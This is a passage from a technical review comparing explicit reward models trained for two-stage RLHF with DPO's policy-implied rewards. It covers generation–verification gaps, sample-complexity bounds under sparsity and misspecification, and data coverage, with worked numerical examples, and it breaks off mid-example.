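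A third possibility is that explicit reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the original pairs, which came from many policies, with a narrower dataset of the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. An iterative round from the DPO policy still raised the smaller model's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%, almost as large a gain as with the original pairs. But a round from the starting model reached only 58.8%, which is 2.0 points above DPO, compared with 6.4 points on the original pairs. They expected the smaller lead because that round mostly relabels the same model's summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o.

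They also asked whether explicit rewards simply generalize better to unfamiliar responses, but found a difference even on held-out pairs from the original dataset. The table gives the validation likelihood, which is the probability a reward assigns to the human choices. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-implied, trained with DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy-implied, without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
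| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The three rewards ranked in the same order when they were used to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries, at least with enough candidates. Swamy and colleagues conclude that better generalization doesn't fully explain the difference between the rewards, because the difference also appears on familiar data.

The likelihoods are weak evidence about ranking, though, because they depend on a reward's scale as well as on how it orders the responses. The explicit reward model also had ten times the policies' learning rate and half their batch size, so it made twice as many updates in its single epoch. DPO's implied reward starts at zero, so a short run at a low learning rate may leave its predictions close to 0.5 even if it ranks most pairs correctly.

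### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that the reward is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it. In their maze example, a reward only has to distinguish routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall from those that don't, while a policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell.

A language model faces a similar problem at each token. With $\beta=1$ and no reference model, the ideal policy's score for a token $a$ after the partial response $s$ is

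$$Q(s,a)=\ln\sum_{y\text{ starting with }s,a}e^{r(x,y)}$$

This is called the soft Q-function in reinforcement learning, and it depends on every possible way of finishing the response. Suppose a response consists of an opening, A or B, and one of four endings. Good responses have a reward of 2, and all others have a reward of 0.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Good endings | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
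| Score $Q$ of the opening | 2.34 | 3.14 |
| Probability of the opening | 31% | 69% |
| Probability of each good ending after it | 71% | 32% |
| Probability of each good response | 22% | 22% |

All the good responses have the same reward, so they should be equally likely. They are, but only because differences in the probabilities of the openings cancel out differences in the probabilities of the endings. To get these probabilities right, the policy has to learn how many good endings follow each opening. An explicit reward model doesn't need to learn this to score a finished response.

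It is less obvious why having to generate answers should affect the amount of data needed. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that choosing an accurate verifier from $K$ candidates, one of them perfect, takes roughly $(\ln K)/\varepsilon$ examples for an error rate of $\varepsilon$. If explicit and policy-implied rewards can represent the same functions, $K$ and therefore this bound are the same for both.

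Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Training an explicit reward model then amounts to searching among simple rewards, and reinforcement learning converts the learned reward into a policy. Two-stage RLHF thus considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches over all policies.

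They prove that two-stage RLHF finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the preferences, if the policy class contains the whole set and the optimization is exact. The proof doesn't establish that real rewards are simple or that training favours simple ones.

This is the opposite of Ng and Jordan's result, in which the generative classifier needs fewer examples even though it models more. The policy has a more complicated function to learn, but DPO, unlike generative training, gives it no extra training signal.

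### Making generation as easy as verification

If this explanation is right, the advantage of two-stage training should disappear on tasks where generating an answer is as easy as verifying one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first task was to write two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and an iterative round starting from the DPO policy raised it to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points compared with 9.6 points for ordinary summaries.

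The second task kept the normal length but replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording appears in the same order in a reference summary. The models had no access to the reference summaries. A perfect reward model would have to encode their exact text, and a policy that encoded the same text could output it. DPO scored 0.354, an iterative round from the DPO policy scored 0.352, and a second epoch of DPO scored 0.358.

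Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. An explicit reward model that can't see the reference summaries can predict ROUGE-L only roughly, and training on a poor reward wouldn't help even if generation were hard. Also, when summaries are two words long, a policy-implied reward has fewer tokens over which to accumulate errors.

Swamy and colleagues argue that ordinary summarization has a simple reward. As evidence, they compared explicit reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and found all three about equally good at choosing among summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. A simple reward would explain this, but a shortage of preference data could also have kept the larger reward models from doing better.

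In the preprint of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data, and the gap between DPO and the iterative round stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. Their hypothesis predicts that the gap eventually disappears with more data. They suggest that the available dataset is far too small for the gap to disappear, and that reward models may also become more complicated as data increase. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, since it could then fit either a constant or a shrinking gap.

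### Verifying without generating

Razin and colleagues address the stronger claim that a policy-implied reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones unless its policy can produce the correct ones. They define a verifier with margin $\delta$ as a reward that scores every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect response to the same prompt.

Their Theorem 1 constructs a policy whose implied reward is such a verifier. Start with the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The implied reward of every correct response is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one. Rescaling only lowers the probabilities, so the total probability of a correct response satisfies

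$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

With a margin of 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148.

| Chance of a correct response from the reference model | Chance from the constructed policy |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 6.7 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 6,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% |

On hard problems, a policy-implied reward can therefore be a perfect verifier even though its policy almost never finds a correct answer.

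The last two rows show that this separation depends on correct answers being rare. If a policy's implied reward meets the definition, its odds of giving a correct response must be at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's odds, because the ratio of policy to reference probability is at least that many times higher for every correct response than for any incorrect one. So if the reference model already succeeds fairly often, a perfect verifier must also be a good generator.

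The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that DPO will find it. In the constructed policy, each token's probability depends on how likely the reference model is to finish the response correctly after that token. Suppose that chance is 10% after one token and 1% after another. The policy must then increase the first token's probability by a factor 6.4 times as large as the second's, although neither partial response is right or wrong yet. Swamy and colleagues consider this kind of look-ahead hard to learn, and the theorem doesn't refute their claim about how much data learning it takes.

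### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues also tested what training produces in practice. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed cycle only requires confirming that each step follows an edge. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can efficiently find a Hamiltonian cycle in every large graph that has one.

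Each prompt described a graph with 10 vertices. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response used an order that didn't. Starting from Pythia-1B, Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 1,000 pairs and tested them on 200 more. They also had the policy write one response to each training and test prompt.

| | Explicit | Policy-implied |
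|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

Other learning rates, values of $\beta$ and graph sizes gave similar results. The policy-implied reward led by 1.3 points, or about 3 of the 200 test pairs, so the two rewards did about equally well.

The experiment shows that a trained policy-implied reward can rank answers its policy can't write, but both halves of the test have limitations. Razin and colleagues describe only preference training, so the policy may have failed partly because it never learned to write a list of vertices in the right format.

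The ranking test may also have been easy. The graphs averaged about 17 of the 45 possible edges, so a random order of the vertices follows an edge at only about 4 of its 10 steps. If the rejected responses were random, a reward could rank the pairs correctly from a rough count of valid steps. Rejected responses with a single invalid step would test verification more strictly.

### Where the two accounts still conflict

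The two papers mostly measure different things. Swamy and colleagues compare the responses that policies generate, while Razin and colleagues compare how rewards rank existing responses. Both can be right, because DPO could produce an accurate reward and a weak policy from the same data. Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may explain why two-stage RLHF produces better policies.

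The remaining disagreement is about ranking. Swamy and colleagues also use the gap to explain why policy-implied rewards had lower validation likelihoods and picked worse summaries, whereas Razin and colleagues attribute these results to the dependence on exact wording. The two explanations differ most clearly for one-token answers. Swamy and colleagues expect the reward and the policy to be equally easy to learn in this case, because a softmax converts rewards directly into a policy. But Razin and colleagues' theorem on exact wording covers the same case, and it shows that only the explicit reward can do better than guessing on unseen answers.

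The experiment with two-word summaries doesn't resolve this, because it compared policies rather than rewards, and most of the words in the test summaries had probably appeared in training. A better test would measure how accurately both rewards rank two-word summaries containing words absent from training.

The ranking results so far fit Razin and colleagues' explanation better. The policy-implied reward failed on the Persona paraphrases, where good answers are trivial to generate, but matched the explicit reward on held-out RewardMATH pairs, where they are much harder to generate. If generation were the main obstacle, the policy-implied reward should have matched the explicit reward on Persona and failed on RewardMATH.

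However, both rewards scored close to 100% on RewardMATH, which can hide a difference in how much data each needed to reach that score. Training both on increasing numbers of Hamiltonian-cycle pairs, with harder rejected responses, would test Swamy and colleagues' claim about rewards more directly.

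## How do data size and model misspecification change the comparison?

Classical theory splits a classifier's error into a part that shrinks as the data grow and a part that remains because the model is wrong. Several papers attempt the same split for two-stage RLHF and DPO. Their proofs mostly assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training finds the best fit, so they leave out the effects of gradient descent that make policy-implied rewards depend on exact wording. In this section, $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $d$ is the number of features a model can use.

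### Bounds that depend on the number of features

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give every prompt and response fixed feature vectors. An explicit reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and a policy is the softmax of a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. A policy's loss is the average true reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy. If both model classes are correct, the loss scales as

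$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Staying close to the reference model also adds a term proportional to $\beta$ to the error of both methods. RLHF can remove this term by setting $\beta$ to zero, but DPO can't, because its other error term would become infinite.

With 1,000 features for each method, $\beta=0.1$ and all constants left out, the two expressions have these values:

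| Preference pairs | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF seems to do better on small datasets and DPO on large ones, which resembles Ng and Jordan's two regimes with the explicit reward in place of naive Bayes. But if both methods use the same features, they can represent the same rewards, and by Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem they arrive at the same policy for the same $\beta$. The smaller of the two methods' bounds must then hold for both, so the reversal can't reflect a real difference between them. The RLHF bound is probably looser on large datasets because it also has to cover $\beta=0$, where the policy always picks the top-scoring response and a tiny error in the reward can change the pick.

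When a dataset has fewer pairs than features, as is usually the case for language models, the two bounds can't show which method is better. True rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, and both bounds are above 1 for datasets this small.

The bounds are more informative when the two classes differ in size. With the best choice of $\beta$, about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's loss scales as $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. DPO then needs $d_P/d_R$ times as many pairs as RLHF to reach the same loss. The proof for DPO requires the policy's features to express every reward in the linear class, so $d_P$ can be smaller than $d_R$ only if some reward features are redundant. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to be largest in tasks with many steps, where the policy can be much more complicated than the reward.

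The bound on the remaining error is multiplied at each gradient step by $1-1/n$ for the explicit reward and by $1-\beta/n$ for DPO. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO could therefore need ten times as many steps for the same reduction. This is only an upper bound for linear models, but it is a reason to be wary of experiments that trained DPO only briefly.

### Unlimited data and a wrong model

Shi and colleagues remove the effect of sample size by assuming unlimited data. What remains depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy model can represent the ideal policy:

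| | Reward model correct | Reward model misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model correct** | Both methods find the ideal policy | DPO finds the ideal policy, RLHF may not |
| **Policy model misspecified** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either method can win |

If the reward model is misspecified, RLHF optimizes the wrong reward in its second stage. If only the policy model is misspecified, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then search for the best policy the model allows. DPO instead searches for the policy whose implied reward best fits the comparisons, which may not be the best policy the model allows.

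An example with three responses covers both cases. A and B have a true reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. If a model's features for C lie exactly halfway between those for A and B, any weighted sum of the features gives C the average of the scores for A and B, so the model can't score C below both.

Suppose first that this constraint applies to the policy but not to the explicit reward. RLHF learns the true rewards and then trains the policy to avoid C, which it can do only by putting nearly all the probability on A or nearly all on B. DPO instead fits the constrained policy directly to the comparisons. Raters prefer A to C, which pushes A's score up and B's down, but they prefer B to C just as often, which pushes the scores the other way. These effects cancel, so DPO leaves the policy at the reference model.

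If the constraint applies to the explicit reward instead, the roles swap. The reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference model, while DPO finds the ideal policy, which splits its probability between A and B. With $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularized objective under the true reward has these values:

| | Constrained policy | Constrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
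| Two-stage RLHF | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| DPO | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Best available policy | 0.890 | 0.959 |

Ranking accuracy follows the same pattern. Whichever reward is constrained gives all three responses the same score and so ranks them no better than guessing, while the other reward ranks both A and B above C. In this example, a policy-implied reward ranks worse only if its form is misspecified.

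When both models are misspecified but can represent the same rewards, the two methods give the same policy. Shi and colleagues also construct examples where one model can represent more rewards than the other. In these examples, the method with the more expressive model does better, whether it uses an explicit reward model or a policy-implied reward.

In one of these examples, the policy has the same constraint as before, and the reward model can represent only one function, which ranks A above C and C above B. This function gets one of the two real preferences right and the other wrong. DPO's implied reward ties every pair, so both rewards have an accuracy of 50%. Yet RLHF's policy reaches 0.729 and DPO's only 0.667, because RLHF's reward at least moves probability towards a good response.

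In another example, a richer reward model hurts. It learns that A and B are 2 better than C, when the true gap is 1, so RLHF pushes its policy further than it should and ends up with the lower value, by about 5 millionths. This proves that RLHF with the richer reward class need not win, but it doesn't show how often this matters.

Shi and colleagues also ask whether DPO can make up this shortfall by training on fresh samples from its current policy, labelled using the true preferences. In their example with a correct reward model and a constrained policy, it can't, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO's objective closer to RLHF's. Fresh samples do help in another example, where the reward and policy classes are identical and both wrong. The options A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and ordinary DPO and RLHF both reach a value of about 15.6. As the policy comes to favour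 A, fresh samples concentrate the comparisons on it, which raises the value to 20.3.

### Can a small β protect DPO from a wrong reward model?

Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that no weighted sum of the features matches exactly. If the best match is off by up to $\epsilon$, their bound for RLHF includes an extra $2\epsilon$ that no amount of data removes. For DPO the extra term is the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a multiple of

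$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{fit}}\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy and $\pi_{\text{fit}}$ is the closest policy in the class. Letting $\beta$ shrink as the data grow seems to make this term vanish, and they conclude that DPO can avoid the error.

That works if the policy class contains $\pi^*$, because the KL divergence is then zero. Otherwise it works only if the divergence stays bounded. The divergence usually grows as $\beta$ falls, because the ideal policy concentrates on the best response and the policies in the class can't concentrate as much.

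Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the policy class contains only that uniform policy. The term is 0.12 at $\beta=1$, 0.43 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.49 at $\beta=0.01$. As $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches 0.5, the reward lost by choosing at random instead of always choosing the better response. Tuning $\beta$ therefore protects DPO from a wrong reward class but not from a wrong policy class.

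### How the choice of pairs affects a misspecified DPO

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* also concerns a policy model that is too small. In its example, DPO favours the second-best of three responses, and that result depends on how often raters compared each pair, as White's theory of misspecified models would predict.

The constrained policy in the A, B and C example behaves the same way. When every pair is equally common, DPO stays at the reference model. If raters compare A with C nine times as often as each other pair, the pull towards A dominates, and the implied rewards become about 0.55 for A, 0 for C and −0.55 for B. The reward now ranks B below C, even though the preferences haven't changed and B is as good as A.

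The policy puts almost all its probability on A, and its value still rises from 0.667 to 0.889, close to the best possible in its class. A misspecified policy can therefore be nearly optimal even when its implied reward misranks a response it almost never produces.

An explicit reward model that can represent the true reward would reach the same answer from either mix of pairs, given enough of each. If the reward model is misspecified instead, its scores depend on the mix, as DPO's do.

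### Restricting real language models

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2-Large (774 million parameters) on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They made the policy weak by freezing the first half of the network's layers, and the reward model weak by training only the last block and the scoring layer. They then compared RLHF with DPO on fresh samples, using three random seeds.

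RLHF did better when the policy was weak and the reward was correct. DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was full or also weak. The results with only one weak model match the theory, and the result with both weak is one of the outcomes it allows.

However, the experiment used the true reward rather than a reward model trained on preferences. This favours RLHF and leaves open whether a reward model the same size as the policy would come close to the true reward. Freezing half a network is also a cruder restriction than a developer would normally choose.

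The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues tested an explicit reward model using a judge model's preferences as the true ones, which need not fit any single scale of rewards. The reward model still predicted 82.4% of them correctly. The test didn't include a policy-implied reward. Both rewards assume the Bradley–Terry model, so there is no obvious reason why either would do better when that assumption fails.

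### Why the policy has more to learn

Shi and colleagues point out that both methods need the same amount of data when each complete response has one feature vector $\psi(y)$. The reward is $\beta\,\theta\cdot\psi(y)$, and the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\theta\cdot\psi(y)}$. The policy's normalizing constant cancels in every comparison, so both methods fit the same logistic regression with the same set of weights.

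Language models normalize at every token, and this breaks the tie. Consider responses of two tokens, an opening $a$ and an ending $b$, with the reward

$$r(a,b)=\beta\big(\theta_0\cdot\psi(a)+\theta_1\cdot\psi(a,b)\big)$$

An explicit reward model can learn $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ directly. The policy has to choose the opening before it knows the ending, so the ideal score of an opening includes what is likely to follow:

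$$\theta_0\cdot\psi(a)+\ln\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\big[e^{\theta_1\cdot\psi(a,b)}\big]$$

The second term is a value function. Like the soft Q-function that Swamy and colleagues use, it sums over the possible continuations, but it weights each one by its probability under the reference model, which is the model that training started from. The policy's target therefore depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the reward. With more tokens, each token's value depends on the values of all the tokens that might follow it.

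In an example with invented numbers, $\beta=1$, opening A has features (1, 0, 1, 0), and opening B has features (0, 1, 0, 1). The reward for the opening has weights (1, 0, 0, 0), so it depends only on the first feature. The second token adds 0.5 for ending 1 and nothing for ending 2. It also adds a term that depends on the opening through the weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.4), equal to 0.5 after A and −0.1 after B. The reference model samples one of the two endings at random.

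| | Ending 1 | Ending 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after opening A | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Reward after opening B | 0.4 | −0.1 |

With either ending, opening A has a reward 1.6 higher than opening B. The explicit reward model can use the bonus because it is part of the second token's features. But the bonus is the same for both endings after a given opening, so it cancels when the policy normalizes over the endings. The policy gives ending 1 a probability of 62% after either opening. To prefer A by the right amount, it has to include the bonus in the probabilities it assigns to the openings.

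| | Explicit reward | Policy-implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to learn for the opening | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Advantage of A from the opening | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Advantage of A from the ending | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total advantage of A | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two rewards agree on every response, but the explicit reward needs only one nonzero weight, while the policy needs four. A reward can be sparse, meaning that only a few features matter, even when the policy is not.

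### How much data sparsity saves

Shi and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. The opening has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect its reward. Error means the average squared error in the reward differences over the training pairs. Constants aside, they prove the following:

- **Explicit reward, exact search.** The error is at most $k\ln d/n$ if the learner finds the best-fitting set of $k$ features.
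- **Explicit reward, penalized weights.** The error is at most $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$ if the learner adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This method, called $\ell_1$ regularization, is computationally feasible.
- **DPO.** The error is at most $d/n$ with ordinary maximum likelihood. In the worst case, no estimator achieves a lower order of error once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2\ln d$.

The logarithm comes from the choice of features. There are at most $d^k$ ways to choose $k$ features from $d$, and the data needed to pick one of them is proportional to $k\ln d$. The next table uses $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$.

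| Preference pairs | Explicit, exact search | Explicit, penalized | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0007 | 0.026 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000007 | 0.0026 | 0.0001 |

Only the last row proves that one method is better. In the first two rows, DPO's figure is an upper bound, so its actual error could be much lower. The lower bound begins at about 7 million pairs, where the exact search clearly has lower error. But nobody trains reward models with this search, which has to choose among about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of features.

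The feasible penalized method may well do better than DPO in practice, but it has no proven advantage at any sample size. Its bound is below $d/n$ only if $n$ is less than $d^2/(k\ln d)$, or about 14,000 pairs here, which is far too few for DPO's lower bound to apply. At sample sizes large enough for the lower bound to apply, the penalized method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's.

The same check limits the result about policies to a range of dataset sizes. For RLHF with the exact search, Shi and colleagues give an upper bound of $\sqrt{dk\ln d/n}$ on the policy's shortfall from the ideal value. For DPO, they give a lower bound of $d^2/n$ on the shortfall. DPO's lower bound exceeds RLHF's upper bound only up to $d^3/(k\ln d)$ pairs. With these numbers, the theorem proves a gap between about 7 and 14 million pairs, but not for larger datasets.

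The construction also favours the explicit reward. Both learners know the second token's weights in advance, and in every training response the second token repeats the first. The lower bound for DPO treats the bonus weights as unknown, even though the bonus is already part of the features that both learners receive. A DPO learner could compute the bonus weights from those features and search only for a policy whose weights differ from them in $k$ places. By one of the paper's lemmas, it would then match the explicit reward's error of $k\ln d/n$.

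Real developers don't know the value function, so they can't make that correction, and it remains true that an explicit reward can be simple in ways that token-by-token normalization destroys. The likely saving is useful but much smaller than the one in the table. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model on a frozen network. With 4,096 features, the ratio of $d$ to $k\ln d$ would then be between 1.6 and 2.9. However, the theorem covers only two-token responses, and longer ones could make the difference larger.

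### Experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs

To test the prediction about sample size, Shi and colleagues trained both rewards on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using one set of labels for the better answer and another for the safer answer. Both rewards started from the same GPT-2-Large model, used the same training settings, and reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward performed better than the policy-implied reward on both kinds of label.

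This result agrees with the theorem's direction but doesn't test its mechanism. The explicit reward had an ordinary scoring layer, with no search for a sparse set of features, and nobody checked whether the true reward was sparse. The same prediction follows from Razin and colleagues' account for a different reason. With fewer training pairs, more of the words in the test responses are new, and a policy-implied reward has learned little about new words.

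The earlier comparisons on UltraFeedback are consistent with this, since the explicit reward's lead was much larger in the study with fewer training pairs. But the two studies also used different training settings, and the pattern didn't hold for mathematics and code.

If the policy-implied reward merely needs more pairs, the gap should close as the dataset grows. If the policy model is misspecified, the gap should level off above zero. Swamy and colleagues found a steady gap between the policies they trained, but over a limited range of data. For rewards, there is some evidence that misspecification is not the main problem, because the policy model Zhang and colleagues used could represent a better reward than DPO had found.

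### Class size and random labels

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by the number of preference functions each reward can represent. They take a finite class $\mathcal F$ that contains the true function $p^*$ and let $\hat p$ be the member that makes the labels most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared Hellinger distance between the two satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[H^2(\hat p,p^*)\big]\le\frac{2\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}$$

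The Hellinger distance measures how different two probabilities are. With a million functions, 1,000 pairs and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.034, about the squared Hellinger distance between a 50% and a 68% chance. With a trillion functions, the bound rises to 0.061. A larger function class weakens the guarantee, but the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of functions.

They argue that the policy-implied class is larger. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the explicit reward's scoring layer has 2,048 weights, while the policy-implied reward's unembedding matrix has about 103 million. But when the whole network is trained, that matrix holds only about 7% of the parameters. Having more parameters also doesn't mean that one class contains the other, as the tie with one feature vector per response illustrates.

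The theorem gives only an upper limit on error, so a larger policy-implied class doesn't necessarily lead to a larger error. A learner with a large class can do as well as one with a small class if training leads it to simple functions. If the smaller class leaves out the true preferences, the theorem doesn't apply to that class. Zhang and colleagues present the bound as a guide to how error scales and limit the comparison to models of the same size.

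Their random-label experiment, in which DPO memorized meaningless labels and the explicit reward model didn't, gives more direct evidence. It is also better controlled than their comparison of ranking accuracy, because they trained both rewards with the same learning rate and batch size. The result held for every value of $\beta$ they tried.

The gap in how well the two classes fit random labels reflects how fast each one learns at least as much as how much each can represent, although the paper interprets it as the latter. The explicit reward model has over a billion trainable parameters and could probably memorize the labels with more training. A policy-implied reward adds up contributions from hundreds of tokens, so one gradient step may simply change it more. Training the explicit reward model on the random labels for many more epochs would show which interpretation is right. Under either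 one, DPO would be more prone to fitting noise in a short run, which is what matters in practice.

### The reverse of Ng and Jordan's prediction

In these linear models, the policy-based method needs more examples than the explicit reward model, the opposite of what we would predict by treating the policy-implied reward as generative and applying Ng and Jordan's result.

| | Ng and Jordan | Rewards in linear models |
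|---|---|---|
| Needs fewer examples | Naive Bayes | Explicit reward |
| Growth in examples needed | $\ln d$ against $d$ | $k\ln d$ against $d$ |
| Condition for the saving | Many informative features | Few informative features |
| Better with unlimited data | Logistic regression | Whichever model class fits better |

The two logarithms arise for different reasons. For naive Bayes, the logarithm comes from estimating each feature separately, which works only if a fixed fraction of the features are informative. For the explicit reward, it comes from searching for the few features that matter. A problem that suits one argument is therefore a poor fit for the other, and neither argument depends on whether the training objective is generative.

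With unlimited data, logistic regression is guaranteed to do at least as well as the other classifier only because both are drawn from the same set of linear rules. The explicit and policy-implied rewards may come from different sets of functions, so either can do better with unlimited data.

The learning curves can still cross if the reward model is slightly wrong and the policy model is correct but larger. For example, suppose that $d_R=100$ and $d_P=10{,}000$ in Nika and colleagues' bounds, and that reward mismatch adds 0.1 to RLHF's loss at every data size. Leaving out constants and the term for staying close to the reference model, RLHF's loss is $\sqrt{100/n}+0.1$ and DPO's is $\sqrt{10{,}000/n}$. RLHF has the lower loss up to 810,000 pairs, and DPO has the lower loss after that. The explicit reward then behaves like naive Bayes, learning quickly but stopping at a worse limit. If the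 policy model is wrong instead, the explicit reward can have both the faster start and the better limit, in which case DPO never catches up.

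## What happens when the policy leaves the preference data?

The bounds for linear models limit a reward's error on responses from the same source as the training pairs. But a trained policy generates its own responses, and training shifts probability towards those with the highest estimated rewards. If the estimate is too high for a response that is rare in the data, the policy may produce that response most of the time. This risk depends on coverage, the extent to which the preference data include the responses a trained policy may produce.

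### Coverage

Suppose the responses in the preference pairs are samples from the reference model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure how well such data cover a policy by the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Global coverage means that the ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference model's probability stays within one limit, $C_{\text{glo}}$, for every possible policy. A policy could always give the reference model's least likely response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least 1 divided by the reference model's probability for that response. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least about $10^{30}$.

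DPO's guarantee depends on $C_{\text{glo}}$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the implied reward on responses from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that the DPO policy falls short of the best value of the KL-regularized objective by at most order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt\varepsilon$. Rare responses make the constant large. A response with reference probability $q$ adds only $q$ times its squared error to $\varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $q$ is one in a million, its reward could be off by 100. If $q$ is zero, nothing limits the error, and the shortfall can be infinite.

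Two-stage RLHF can manage with less. Suppose the explicit reward $\hat r$ always lies between $-R$ and $R$. The RLHF policy does at least as well as the reference model on the objective it maximizes, so

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\ge\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]\quad\Rightarrow\quad\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence is at most 20. The data then need to cover only policies within that distance, a weaker condition called local coverage. For the exact RLHF optimum, $C(\pi)$ can't exceed $e^{2R/\beta}$, or about 485 million here. This bound is far below $10^{30}$ but still too large for a useful guarantee, so the theorem is better evidence of which method is more exposed than of how much either one loses.

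The proof assumes that the explicit reward is bounded, and Song and colleagues accept that RLHF could fail in the same way if it were not. Developers often clip or normalize explicit rewards, but nothing comparable limits a log ratio. RLHF must also estimate the KL divergence on samples from the current policy. DPO computes log ratios only for responses in the dataset, so its loss does not directly penalize probability that moves to other responses.

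Song and colleagues tested a fix called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO's loss and estimates it on fresh, unlabelled samples. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO had a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO, and a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4%. With a policy half that size, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still did worse than published results for full RLHF, so the missing penalty probably isn't DPO's only problem.

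### One observed pair and three responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a minimal example of probability moving outside the data. The reference model gives responses A and B a probability of one half each and never produces C. The only preference pair has A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. If the trained policy gives A and B the probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

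$$\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac ba\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b=0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly. RLHF can't reach this policy, because any probability on C would make the KL penalty infinite.

Real language models give every response some probability, which weakens the contrast. An explicit reward model that scored C highly enough would then lead RLHF to the same policy. In practice, how training changes C's probability depends on the parameters it shares with the probabilities of A and B.

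To see how C can gain, take an invented example with $\beta=1$. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The policy has one trainable parameter, $t$, which adds $t$ to A's score before the softmax and $3t$ to C's, and leaves B's unchanged.

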